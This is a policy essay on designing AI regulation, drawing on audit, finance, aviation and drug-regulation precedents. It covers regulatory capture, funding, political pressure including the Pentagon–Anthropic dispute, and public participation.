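Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but the true figure, based on the repeated measurements, was 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors who worked in both groups reported more honestly at factories under the new rules, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than the auditors' characters.

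The factories also polluted less, by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator. This is unusually strong evidence because the researchers chose at random which factories got the new system. But they changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show how much randomly assigning auditors would achieve without better pay and repeated measurements.

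AI audits could copy this design quite easily. The White House Accord currently lets each company hire its own auditor. A public body could instead assign auditors from an approved list, collect the fees and have a second team repeat some of the tests. Tests are also simpler to repeat on software than on smoke, provided the second team gets the same version of the model. However, AI has no numerical legal limit like Gujarat's that both teams could compare their results with.

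### Rating agencies before 2008

Credit-rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors originally paid for the ratings. In the 1930s American regulators began to rely on them, for example by forbidding banks to buy poorly rated bonds. In the 1970s the agencies began to charge the borrowers instead. By then, borrowers effectively needed a good rating to sell bonds to banks and pension funds, as *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) recounts.

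In the years before 2008, banks bundled risky home loans into new securities and paid agencies such as Moody's to rate them. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called the rating agencies essential to the disaster, but it also blamed lenders, banks and government regulators. Clark and Hadfield oversimplify when they write that an official inquiry blamed the collapse squarely on the agencies.

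The rating agencies faced little threat from courts or regulators. Courts often treated ratings as opinions protected as free speech, and OpenAI now offers a similar defence for what ChatGPT tells its users. A 2006 law gave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, more power over the agencies but forbade it to regulate how they arrived at their ratings. Even after the crisis, the SEC could not easily threaten to withdraw its approval of an agency, because so many financial rules depended on the ratings. If an AI law relied on two or three private assessors, its regulator could find it just as hard to dismiss them.

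### The audit regulator created after Enron

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding its debts for years. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from auditing the company and $27 million from advising it. At the time, American accounting firms relied mostly on one another to check their work.

In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. It is a private nonprofit body, but the SEC appoints its members and approves its rules and budget. Listed companies and brokers pay for it through a compulsory fee, so an accounting firm cannot reduce the board's income by leaving. The board inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least once every three years. The same law banned auditors from selling many kinds of advice to the companies they audit and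 gave the choice of auditor to independent directors, although the audited company still pays the auditor.

The board found serious faults in 46% of the audits it examined in 2023 and 39% in 2024. A serious fault means the auditor did not have enough evidence for its opinion, even if the accounts were correct. The board deliberately selects difficult audits, so the typical audit is probably better.

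Its inspections seem to make auditors more careful. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux studied the auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some of whom worked in countries that refused to let the board inspect them. Auditors who could be inspected were more likely to warn that a company might fail and to report weaknesses in its controls. This evidence is weaker than the Gujarat experiment, because countries that allow inspections may also differ in other ways, but it supports the same conclusion.

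Inspectors can also come under the influence of the firms they inspect. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, hired an employee of the US board that inspects auditors, who brought a confidential list of the audits the board planned to examine. Others at the board leaked later lists, and KPMG staff used them to improve their files before the inspections. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI regulator that kept some of its tests secret would face the same risk whenever a tester left for a job at one of the companies.

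### An industry that pays for its own regulator

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees American stockbrokers, and the White House is reportedly considering a similar body for AI. FINRA is a self-regulatory organization, a body that an industry funds to make and enforce rules for its members under government supervision. It is private, but firms that sell securities to the public generally have to join. It licenses more than 600,000 people, examines about 3,000 firms and can fine or expel them.

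FINRA's members pay fees based on their revenue, number of brokers and trading volume. These fees give it a budget of more than $1 billion a year without a vote in Congress. People from outside the industry must hold more board seats than people from within it, though members elect some of the industry's representatives. The SEC must approve most changes to FINRA's rules, can overturn its penalties and inspects its work.

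FINRA does punish large members. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million, its largest penalty ever, for misleading customers, suffering outages and letting poorly supervised software approve people for risky trades. That was roughly 7% of Robinhood's revenue the year before, proportionately much more than the $1 million fines in American state laws on AI.

But FINRA has also missed enormous frauds. Between 2003 and 2005 its predecessor received credible warnings from at least five sources that the financier Allen Stanford was running a fraud. He continued until 2009 and took about $7 billion from investors. FINRA's own inquiry found that staff had hesitated partly because Stanford's bank was offshore and they doubted that its certificates of deposit counted as securities. The SEC also had warnings about Stanford and was slow to act, so a government agency would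 not necessarily have done better.

FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary records, which lets outsiders test how well the system works. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used these records to show that about 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and that these advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found work at another firm in the industry within a year. FINRA therefore allowed many repeat offenders to keep advising customers.

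A private regulator also raises a constitutional problem. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a member before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because a private body may not use government power without government supervision. A similar body for AI might have to wait for officials to confirm its most urgent orders.

FINRA also has thousands of members, so no single firm pays for much of its budget. A body for frontier AI might have six members. Unless the law made membership and payment compulsory, one large company could threaten to leave or withhold its fees, which could take away a sixth of the body's income or more.

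### Regulatory markets

Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a different role for private regulators in what they called "regulatory markets". The government would decide what regulation should achieve, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators would design ways to achieve it and apply for a licence. Every car company would have to hire a licensed regulator, but could choose which one and switch later. The government would measure the results and suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator whose customers had too many accidents.

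The private regulators would compete on cost and convenience, since all must meet the government's standard. Clark and Hadfield hope that profits would attract engineers governments cannot afford, and that regulators would invent better methods than written rules and occasional inspections. For example, a private regulator might continuously analyse data from cars and correct dangerous behaviour before it caused a crash. Several American bills take a related approach and would license independent verification organizations to check AI developers.

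The main weakness is that companies choose and pay their regulators, as in Gujarat, so a regulator can attract customers by being lenient. The government has to notice this and be willing to revoke the regulator's licence. Clark and Hadfield accept that without strong public oversight private regulators may compete by lowering their standards. They cite evidence that, after an embarrassing error, the rating agency S&P won back business by giving more generous ratings.

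Oversight is feasible for cars because there are enough crashes to count. A government could not wait to see which private regulator's customers caused fewer AI catastrophes, so it would have to judge each regulator's methods, which requires much of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to supply. The scheme is also meant for a market with many companies, where officials would watch five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and the paper warns that a market with two or three companies could hardly support competing regulators. The idea suits the many businesses that use AI in products better than it suits frontier developers.

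Clark and Hadfield find two existing systems more encouraging. In one, a programme for medical devices, five countries accept a single inspection by an approved private auditor, and officials accompany some auditors to check their work. The number of manufacturers taking part grew from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. This growth is good evidence that companies like the system, but it is not evidence that devices became safer. Under the EU's older rules for medical devices, a private body approved the French manufacturer PIP. The body usually announced its visits in advance, and PIP hid the cheap industrial silicone it was putting into breast implants until a French government inspection in 2010.

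Another example is legal services in England and Wales, where a public board oversees several approved regulators of lawyers. Most of them cover a single branch of the profession, so they compete very little. In 2023 the law firm Axiom Ince collapsed with about £60 million of its clients' money missing. A review for the public board found that the firm's regulator had not acted adequately, but the review came the next year, after the clients had lost their money.

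### Investigators who cannot punish

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and major accidents on railways, roads, water and pipelines. It has about 400 staff and cannot make rules, fine anyone or ground an aircraft. Congress took it out of the transportation department in 1974 because investigators often have to decide whether a regulator in that department contributed to an accident. An agency that both wrote the rules and investigated crashes would have a reason to blame the pilot rather than its own rules.

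The National Transportation Safety Board can demand documents and take wreckage for testing. It lets the manufacturer, the airline, the unions and the FAA contribute experts, but it excludes lawyers and insurers and writes the conclusions itself. Those conclusions cannot be used as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which makes people more willing to talk but prevents victims from using them to support their claims. Relying on company experts is also risky, because the manufacturer may know more about its aircraft than the investigators do.

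After an investigation, the board sends recommendations to whoever can prevent the next accident. The transportation department must reply within 90 days and explain any refusal. Recipients don't have to comply, but the board publishes its recommendations and the replies, and repeats its advice after later accidents, which makes a refusal embarrassing. By the board's own count, recipients have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations, though that figure weights easy and hard ones equally.

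Difficult safety recommendations can take decades to carry out. After two trains collided in Connecticut in 1969, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) called for technology that would stop a train automatically if its driver made a mistake. Railways objected to the cost. Congress did not require the technology until 2008, after a collision in California killed 25 people, and railways finished installing it in December 2020. By the NTSB's count, it could have prevented about 300 deaths in the meantime.

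The response was much faster after the January 2025 collision over Washington, which killed 67 people. Within six weeks, the NTSB reported that helicopters and airliners had come close to each other near Reagan National Airport 15,214 times in about three years, including 85 times when they were dangerously close. It recommended closing a helicopter route while planes used certain runways, and the FAA restricted the route the same week. The FAA could have found this pattern before the collision in records it already had, but like SVB's supervisors, it did not act on the evidence. As an independent investigator, the NTSB could say so publicly.

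No country has a comparable board for AI. After the attack on Hugging Face, the public had to rely mainly on what the companies disclosed, until California sued OpenAI. A lawsuit is meant to decide who should pay, and the defendant has good reason to reveal as little as possible. An investigation board could look for causes that nobody is legally responsible for, and could examine near misses. It could also run the same model on the same task many times, which is impossible with a crashed aircraft. But the board would need a law that forbids the company from deleting the model and its records.

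Such a board would be cheaper than a regulator and less threatening to companies, but it would have to wait for something to go wrong. Aviation can learn from accidents because even a terrible crash does limited damage. The worst AI accidents that people fear might do so much damage that there would be no chance to apply the lessons.

### "New rules?" and the duty to promote growth

Davies and Smakman compared how the UK regulates medicines, finance and carbon emissions, and drew lessons for AI. They relied on three commissioned case studies, each based on published research, interviews and workshops with experts. These studies can show what experienced people think went wrong, but not how the same regulator would have performed under different rules.

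They found that regulation usually grew in response to scandals, and that waiting for better evidence can be a mistake because governments often need regulation to gather it. They recommend independent institutions with legal powers and enough money, and want regulators and other independent bodies to develop the tests so that companies cannot rig them. Voluntary schemes can help but cannot replace public oversight. Products also need to be monitored after their release, although some of the sectors they studied do this poorly because they lack resources. They suggest an ombudsman for people who suffer harm, similar to the one that handles complaints about British financial companies.

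Governments can act before the worst harm arrives, as Britain has done on carbon emissions. The country's early targets were not binding and achieved little. The Climate Change Act of 2008 made targets legally binding and created an expert committee that reports on progress every year. The committee cannot punish ministers for missing a target, but citizens can take the government to court for breaking the Act. Campaigners have twice won rulings that the government's plans were inadequate.

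The report also warns against giving regulators a duty to promote growth, innovation or competitiveness. Davies and Smakman conclude from the evidence on medicines and finance that such duties can weaken safety work without much public benefit. Britain has instead been adding them. Since 2023 its main financial regulators have had a secondary duty to help the economy grow and compete internationally, and in 2024 the government extended a more general growth duty to the regulators of energy, water and communications.

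Britain's experience before 2008 supports the warning. The Financial Services Authority, then the bank regulator, had to take London's competitiveness into account. Its 2011 report on the failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland described sustained political pressure to regulate with a "light touch" and protect London's position. In 2007 the authority had fewer than five people supervising the bank, which was one of the largest in the world. Parliament abolished the authority in 2012 and gave its successors no competitiveness duty until 2023, when the new version arrived.

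Still, this is one regulator with many faults, and politicians might have pressed it just as hard without a growth duty in its statute. Supporters of growth duties also reasonably worry that a regulator blamed for accidents but not credited for useful products may be too cautious, as critics said of the FDA in the 1970s. Parliament could deal with that by making a regulator publish how long its decisions take and what they cost, without asking it to promote the companies it supervises.

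## How can an agency be kept answerable to citizens?

A regulator with no duty to promote growth can still end up serving the companies it supervises. Politicians can misuse it too, for example to punish a company that criticises them. Protecting an agency from one danger can make the other worse. If politicians can't dismiss an agency's officials, they will find it harder to misuse the agency, but voters will also find it harder to remove officials who side with the industry.

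### How an industry wins over its regulator

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually seek regulation themselves, offering politicians votes and money in return, and that it works mainly for their benefit, for instance through licences that keep competitors out. This challenged many economists' assumption that governments regulate industries to protect the public.

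Small groups have an advantage in this exchange. Suppose a weak rule saves six AI companies $600 million a year and costs 260 million American adults $1.3 billion. Each company gains $100 million, enough to pay for many lobbyists, while each adult loses $5 and may never notice.

Stigler's theory does not fit every case. In 1978 Congress ended federal control of air fares and routes, although most large airlines wanted to keep it. But the theory explains why an agency may need protection even without bribery.

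Companies can use their knowledge to influence officials. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI regulators are especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and officials know less than the companies do. Without lying, a company can choose which test results to show. It can also submit so much technical material that only well-funded groups can reply, a tactic the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls "information capture".

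The prospect of a job in industry may also influence officials. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad found in 2016 that 15 of 26 cancer-drug reviewers who had left the FDA went on to work for or advise drug companies. A reviewer who hopes for such a job may go easy on a future employer. But companies may also want to hire officials who have proved tough and skilled. Ed deHaan and colleagues reported in 2015 that SEC lawyers who later joined firms defending companies had generally been more aggressive in enforcement than those who didn't. A ban on such moves might therefore keep experts out of government without making officials stricter. A waiting period of a year or two would deter fewer of them.

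Officials can also come to share the industry's outlook. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this "cultural capture" and thinks regulators adopt the views of people they identify with, admire or often meet. It is hard to detect because the officials sincerely believe what they say. An AI agency would face this risk from the start because many of the people who can test advanced models have worked at the companies that make them.

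### How to prove capture

*Law Proofing the Future* cites a broad definition of capture, under which it covers any way that special interests affect what the state does. By that standard, a company that correctly pointed out a mistake in a draft rule would have captured the regulator. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, and David Moss, of Harvard Business School, set a stricter standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). Anyone who alleges capture has to do three things:

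1. Explain what the public interest requires, in terms that evidence could contradict.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted.
3. Show that the industry meant to bring this about, and acted in a way that probably caused at least part of the change.

Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a new agency, from weak capture, where the rules still do more good than harm. Proof that companies have influenced an agency is therefore not enough to justify abolishing it.

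New York's RAISE Act shows how hard these tests are to meet. Technology companies lobbied against the bill, and the final law dropped its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. But opponents thought the ban was too vague to obey, so an investigator would first have to show that it served the public. Governor Hochul may also have wanted a law closer to California's for her own reasons.

Research on AI has not yet met this standard. In 2024 Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence policy. Fifteen mentioned companies' power to set the agenda, and ten mentioned their influence over academic research. Most worried that capture would produce weak rules or none, whereas Stigler had stressed rules that shut out competitors. The interviews can help researchers decide where to look, but they collected opinions about companies' influence and did not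 measure it.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 US government consultations about AI. In comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law. This is evidence against the idea that companies use public comments to overwhelm officials with studies. However, citation counts do not show what companies say in private meetings or which evidence officials believe.

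Groups other than AI companies could also capture an agency. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, points out that AI threatens the income of lawyers, media companies, universities and many other groups. They could press an agency to block useful products in the name of safety. They would have fewer opportunities to do this if the agency had a short list of serious harms to prevent.

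### Lobbying and the 2026 elections

OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025. Meta spent about $26 million, though it lobbies on many subjects besides AI. The industry has since put far more into elections, mostly through super PACs, political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

The largest network, Leading the Future, raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. It wants a single set of national AI rules in place of state laws. Public First Action, a rival group that favours stricter oversight, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that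 some of its other donors are anonymous. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they are independent of these groups. Meta planned to spend another $65 million on state elections, according to Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

The spending had mixed results. The figures below come from Scripps News, the Los Angeles Times, UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, and the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. Guardrails Alliance is another group that wants tougher rules.

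| Candidate | Spending by AI-related groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores, Democratic primary, New York | More than $8 million against him from Leading the Future | Lost |
| Al Olszewski, Republican primary, Montana | $877,000 for his opponent from Leading the Future | Lost by 30 points |
| Darline Graham, Republican, US Senate, South Carolina | $4.8 million in support from two pro-industry committees | Lost in November |
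| Aaron Flint, Republican, US House, Montana | More than $500,000 in support from Leading the Future, and more than $1 million against him from Guardrails Alliance | Lost in November |
| Jimmy Gomez, Democrat, US House, California | More than $1 million against him from Guardrails Alliance | Lost in November |

Money probably matters more in primaries, where fewer people vote and many candidates are unknown. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two biggest networks spent $50.7 million on primaries but put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Most of Leading the Future's other candidates won in November, but many were already expected to win.

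These results do not measure the whole effect, because Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act and other lawmakers may now hesitate to sponsor similar bills. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, told WIRED that this intimidation was the purpose. But the losses in November also gave lawmakers a reason to be less afraid, and Brockman withdrew a further $25 million donation in September.

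An agency's founding law could not stop this spending, because the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United* protects it. But the law could require the agency's leaders to disclose their meetings with companies and forbid them from owning shares in the industry.

### Who pays the regulator

An agency that depends on taxes can lose its budget when the legislature changes hands or companies lobby for cuts. User fees, which regulated companies pay, spare taxpayers the cost and can grow with the industry, but the companies may expect something in return.

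Taxes and company fees both fund the FDA. Congress introduced fees for drug reviews in 1992. They paid for 7% of the drug review programme in 1993 and 78% in 2024, according to an FDA official speaking at a meeting covered in *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees as reauthorization process begins* (Eglovitch, 2025). A company now pays more than $4 million to submit a drug application with clinical data. Across the whole FDA, fees supply $3.6 billion of the $7.1 billion budget in 2026, according to *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Since 2021, fee income has risen by about 32% and tax funding by about 4%.

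In return for the fees, the FDA promised to decide on 90% of ordinary applications within ten months and on urgent ones within six. The law expires every five years, so the agency has to renegotiate its goals with the companies, which it does in private. It holds separate meetings for the public. *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021* (Ziaks, Koda and colleagues, 2026) found that 45 of the 54 people who attended these meetings in the latest completed round had ties to the drug industry. Many represented patient groups. The next agreement would keep the existing timetables and add outside assessments of how reviews are working, according to *What's New in PDUFA VIII* (2026), a summary by BIO, an industry group that took part in the talks.

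Carpenter studied whether the deadlines made officials careless. He compared drugs approved shortly before a deadline with other drugs approved between 1993 and 2005. The FDA found errors in his data, and he published corrected figures. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks* reports that, in the corrected figures, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline later received the most serious safety warning or left the market, compared with 5% of the other 226. Those percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few errors could change the result noticeably.

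In a longer study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that drugs approved then had more safety problems. They suspected that reviewers had too little time at the end to discuss warnings and labels. In *Time Enough for Safety*, FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli corrected what they saw as errors, allowed for other differences between the drugs, and found no robust or statistically significant link between approval near a deadline and safety problems. A drug with a difficult safety record may take longer to review and so reach the deadline more often. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, the FDA had also said that its deadlines were guidelines it could miss.

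Even if Carpenter is right, the fees may have done more good than harm. Tomas Philipson estimated that faster reviews saved far more life-years than were lost to dangerous drugs, even at his upper limit for those losses. Philipson and Sun valued the gain from faster reviews at $18 billion to $31 billion and the cost of reduced safety at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) estimated that drug makers gained $11 billion to $13 billion and patients gained $5 billion to $19 billion.

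These calculations compare the FDA under fees with the slow, understaffed FDA that came before. They do not show that companies had to pay for the extra reviewers, since taxes could have paid for them too. They also concern review times more than standards of evidence, which critics think the fees harmed later and less visibly. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* cites research suggesting that repeated negotiations gave companies more influence and led the FDA to accept weaker data. The 2012 law that renewed the fees also relaxed the conditions for some fast routes to approval. Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers (2024), in *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, found that 74% of new drugs approved after that law used at least one special designation or fast route, up from 49% before 1992. But patients had also campaigned for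 faster access, so the industry was not the only cause.

The European Medicines Agency gets about 90% of its income from fees, a larger share than the FDA, yet it has usually been slower to approve drugs. This suggests that the share matters less than what companies can demand in exchange for paying. EU law sets the European agency's fees, and unlike the FDA, the agency does not have to renegotiate its goals with drug makers every five years.

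An AI agency could therefore charge companies a compulsory levy under a formula set in law, while the legislature decided how much the agency could spend and how fast it must work. The law should also let officials pause the agency's deadlines when a company's evidence is incomplete. If six companies split the levy for a $300 million budget equally, each would pay $50 million, which Anthropic earned in about seven hours in the third quarter of 2026. No arrangement would be completely safe from politics. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which protects American borrowers, is funded by the Federal Reserve to avoid yearly votes in Congress, but in 2025 Congress nearly halved the maximum it could draw.

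### Pressure from presidents and ministers

For ninety years, many American agencies had another protection. The president appointed members of commissions such as the FTC for fixed terms and could dismiss them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court accepted this arrangement in 1935, but overruled that decision by six votes to three on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case over Trump's dismissal of the FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter.

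The Supreme Court held that the FTC uses executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The Court reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so the president must be able to dismiss whoever uses it. Chief Justice John Roberts presented this as a form of accountability, writing that officials whom the president can dismiss remain "accountable to the President, and the President to the people", according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*.

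Roberts's argument has some force, because voters cannot remove a commissioner. But they cannot vote out a second-term president either, since that president cannot run again. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the decision upset more than a century of practice, and she asked why the Federal Reserve should be an exception. On the same day, the Court ruled against Trump's dismissal of a Federal Reserve governor. The Congressional Research Service interprets that ruling as upholding the governors' protection because of the central bank's distinct history. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes it more narrowly, as a finding that the administration had not let the governor argue her case.

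A new AI commission with power to make rules or punish companies would almost certainly fall under the *Slaughter* decision. Congress could still require Senate approval of its members, a minimum number of members for any decision, or the vote of at least one member from the other party. But a president could then stop the agency from working by dismissing enough members, as happened in 2025 to the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between workers and employers. Requiring the agency to publish its criteria, give written reasons and defend its decisions in court may be more reliable, because the president cannot dismiss judges.

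Britain has no equivalent of *Slaughter*, but its ministers also influence regulators through appointments. The government wanted the Competition and Markets Authority to do more for economic growth, and in January 2025 it pushed out the authority's chair and temporarily replaced him with a former head of Amazon's British business. EU law protects some national regulators more strongly. In 2014 the Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had broken EU law by ending its data protection commissioner's term early. The AI Office lacks this kind of independence because it is part of the European Commission.

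### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how a government can use a broad power against one company. Anthropic had a $200 million contract and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

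After labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March 2026, the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work, even though it could have just found another supplier. It relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended one of the designations on 26 March. She found evidence that the department was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in the press, which she called "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. In August the court ruled for Anthropic again, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported. The law at issue covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and the court held that openly enforcing limits in a contract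 was neither. But the Pentagon said Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk, according to Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*.

On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. This law also covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product's design or operation, and the majority decided that Anthropic did this when it trained Claude to refuse certain tasks. The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but thought them irrelevant, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that Anthropic has challenged the ruling.

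The Pentagon had a legitimate worry, since a military cannot depend on software that might refuse an order in the middle of an operation. But that worry is a better reason to change suppliers than to restrict what contractors use. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that, after the Washington ruling, the government may now be able to use this power against other American companies whose restrictions get in its way. Those restrictions could include almost any safeguard in a model, since nearly all safeguards limit what a customer can do with it.

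A president who controlled an AI regulator could put similar pressure on a company by delaying its next release. An AI law could reduce this danger by defining the grounds for an order narrowly, so that a company's safeguards or public criticism could never count as a violation. It could also keep safety decisions away from the departments that buy AI. Courts would still be needed. Judge Lin acted within about three weeks, fast enough to limit the damage from one designation, but the other stayed in force.

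### How citizens take part in other sectors

Keeping companies and politicians from controlling an agency does not by itself give citizens a say in its decisions. Americans most commonly get a say through public comment. A federal agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments from anyone and consider them before it decides.

Tran and colleagues review studies suggesting that agencies respond to public comments, but that businesses have more influence than other groups. An analysis of 854 federal rules found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Officials may cite a comment mainly to protect the rule in court. A survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials found that they valued data and technical recommendations, which ordinary people seldom have. Mass comment campaigns seem to have little effect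 and are easy to fake. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of about 22 million comments on a 2017 internet rule were fraudulent. Language models make fake comments easier to write and harder to detect.

Funded consumer advocates can supply the expertise that individuals lack. Many American states pay a public office to represent households when electricity companies ask to raise prices. These advocates can hire economists, question the company's witnesses and appeal. The economist Stephen Littlechild studied Florida's office and found that about three-quarters of the value of cuts in utility charges between 1976 and 2002 came from settlements it helped negotiate. Some of those cuts might have happened anyway, but this is better evidence of influence than we have for most public comments. California also makes utilities reimburse outside groups that contribute substantially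 to a decision. An AI agency could fund an advocate in the same way and require it to represent people who don't use AI products as well as those who do.

Complaint databases let officials and customers see patterns that no single person could. The CFPB sends each complaint to the company it's about and publishes many of them. Yiwei Dou and Yongoh Roh found that after the bureau began to publish mortgage complaints, applications fell more at banks with more complaints in the area. Published complaints could therefore lose a bank business. But a database depends on people knowing who harmed them, and people harmed by someone else's use of AI often don't.

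An ombudsman can settle individual disputes without a lawsuit. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service is free for customers, and its decisions bind the company if the customer accepts them. It handled more than two million complaints about payment protection insurance, which banks had often sold to people who could not use it or did not know they had bought it. Banks repaid more than £38 billion under the wider compensation effort. Ombudsmen can therefore change outcomes on a large scale, but these bad sales had gone on for years. A similar service could handle many complaints about AI products, though not a disaster that injured thousands of people at once.

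Employees often know about a danger before anyone outside does. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees revealed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. In health care, where a whistleblower can receive part of the money the government recovers, employees revealed 41%. Rewards can also encourage false claims, but Dyck, Morse and Zingales found no sign of more frivolous lawsuits in health care.

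AI companies are good candidates for whistleblower rewards because their most dangerous work takes place in private. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements under which they could lose their shares if they criticised the company. California's SB 53 now protects whistleblowers, and the EU's AI Office opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025. Neither offers rewards on the American health-care model, and a researcher who reports an employer may still give up a very large income. A reward would help only where the government could collect a large penalty to pay it from.

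Citizens' assemblies bring together randomly chosen people to hear experts, discuss a question and make recommendations. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended in 2017 that the country allow abortion, and 66% of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban the next year. France's climate assembly had less influence. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass on its proposals unfiltered, but the government weakened or dropped many of the 149 it made. The assembly's 150 members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average. In Ireland, politicians had a clear question to answer and voters made the final decision. Belgium held a similar panel on AI in 2024, with 60 citizens giving non-binding advice.

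A citizens' assembly could help an AI agency decide how much risk the public should accept, a question that experts cannot settle alone. The agency would have to reply publicly to each of the assembly's recommendations by a fixed date. Assemblies would be a poor way to judge whether a particular model was safe, because members would depend entirely on the experts they heard.

### What people want from AI regulation

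Polls consistently find support for stricter rules on AI. In August 2024 the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults whether they were more concerned that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. 58% chose not far enough, and 21% chose too far. Pew did not mention any drawbacks of regulation in the question or suggest who should regulate.

In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. 80% chose the rules and 9% chose faster development. But people who accept slower development in a survey may still object when a useful product arrives late.

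British opinion is similar. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 UK residents in late 2024. 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, and 88% said it was important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of a product that posed a risk of serious harm. Few people would disagree about a product described that way, so the second result shows support for the power in principle but gives little guidance on when to use it.

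The issue's effect on votes is less clear. In an exit poll after the November 2026 elections, 56% of American voters called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their decision, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. The question combined AI with data centres, which many people blame for higher electricity bills. HR NEWS noted shortly before the elections that voters did not yet rank AI among their most important issues.

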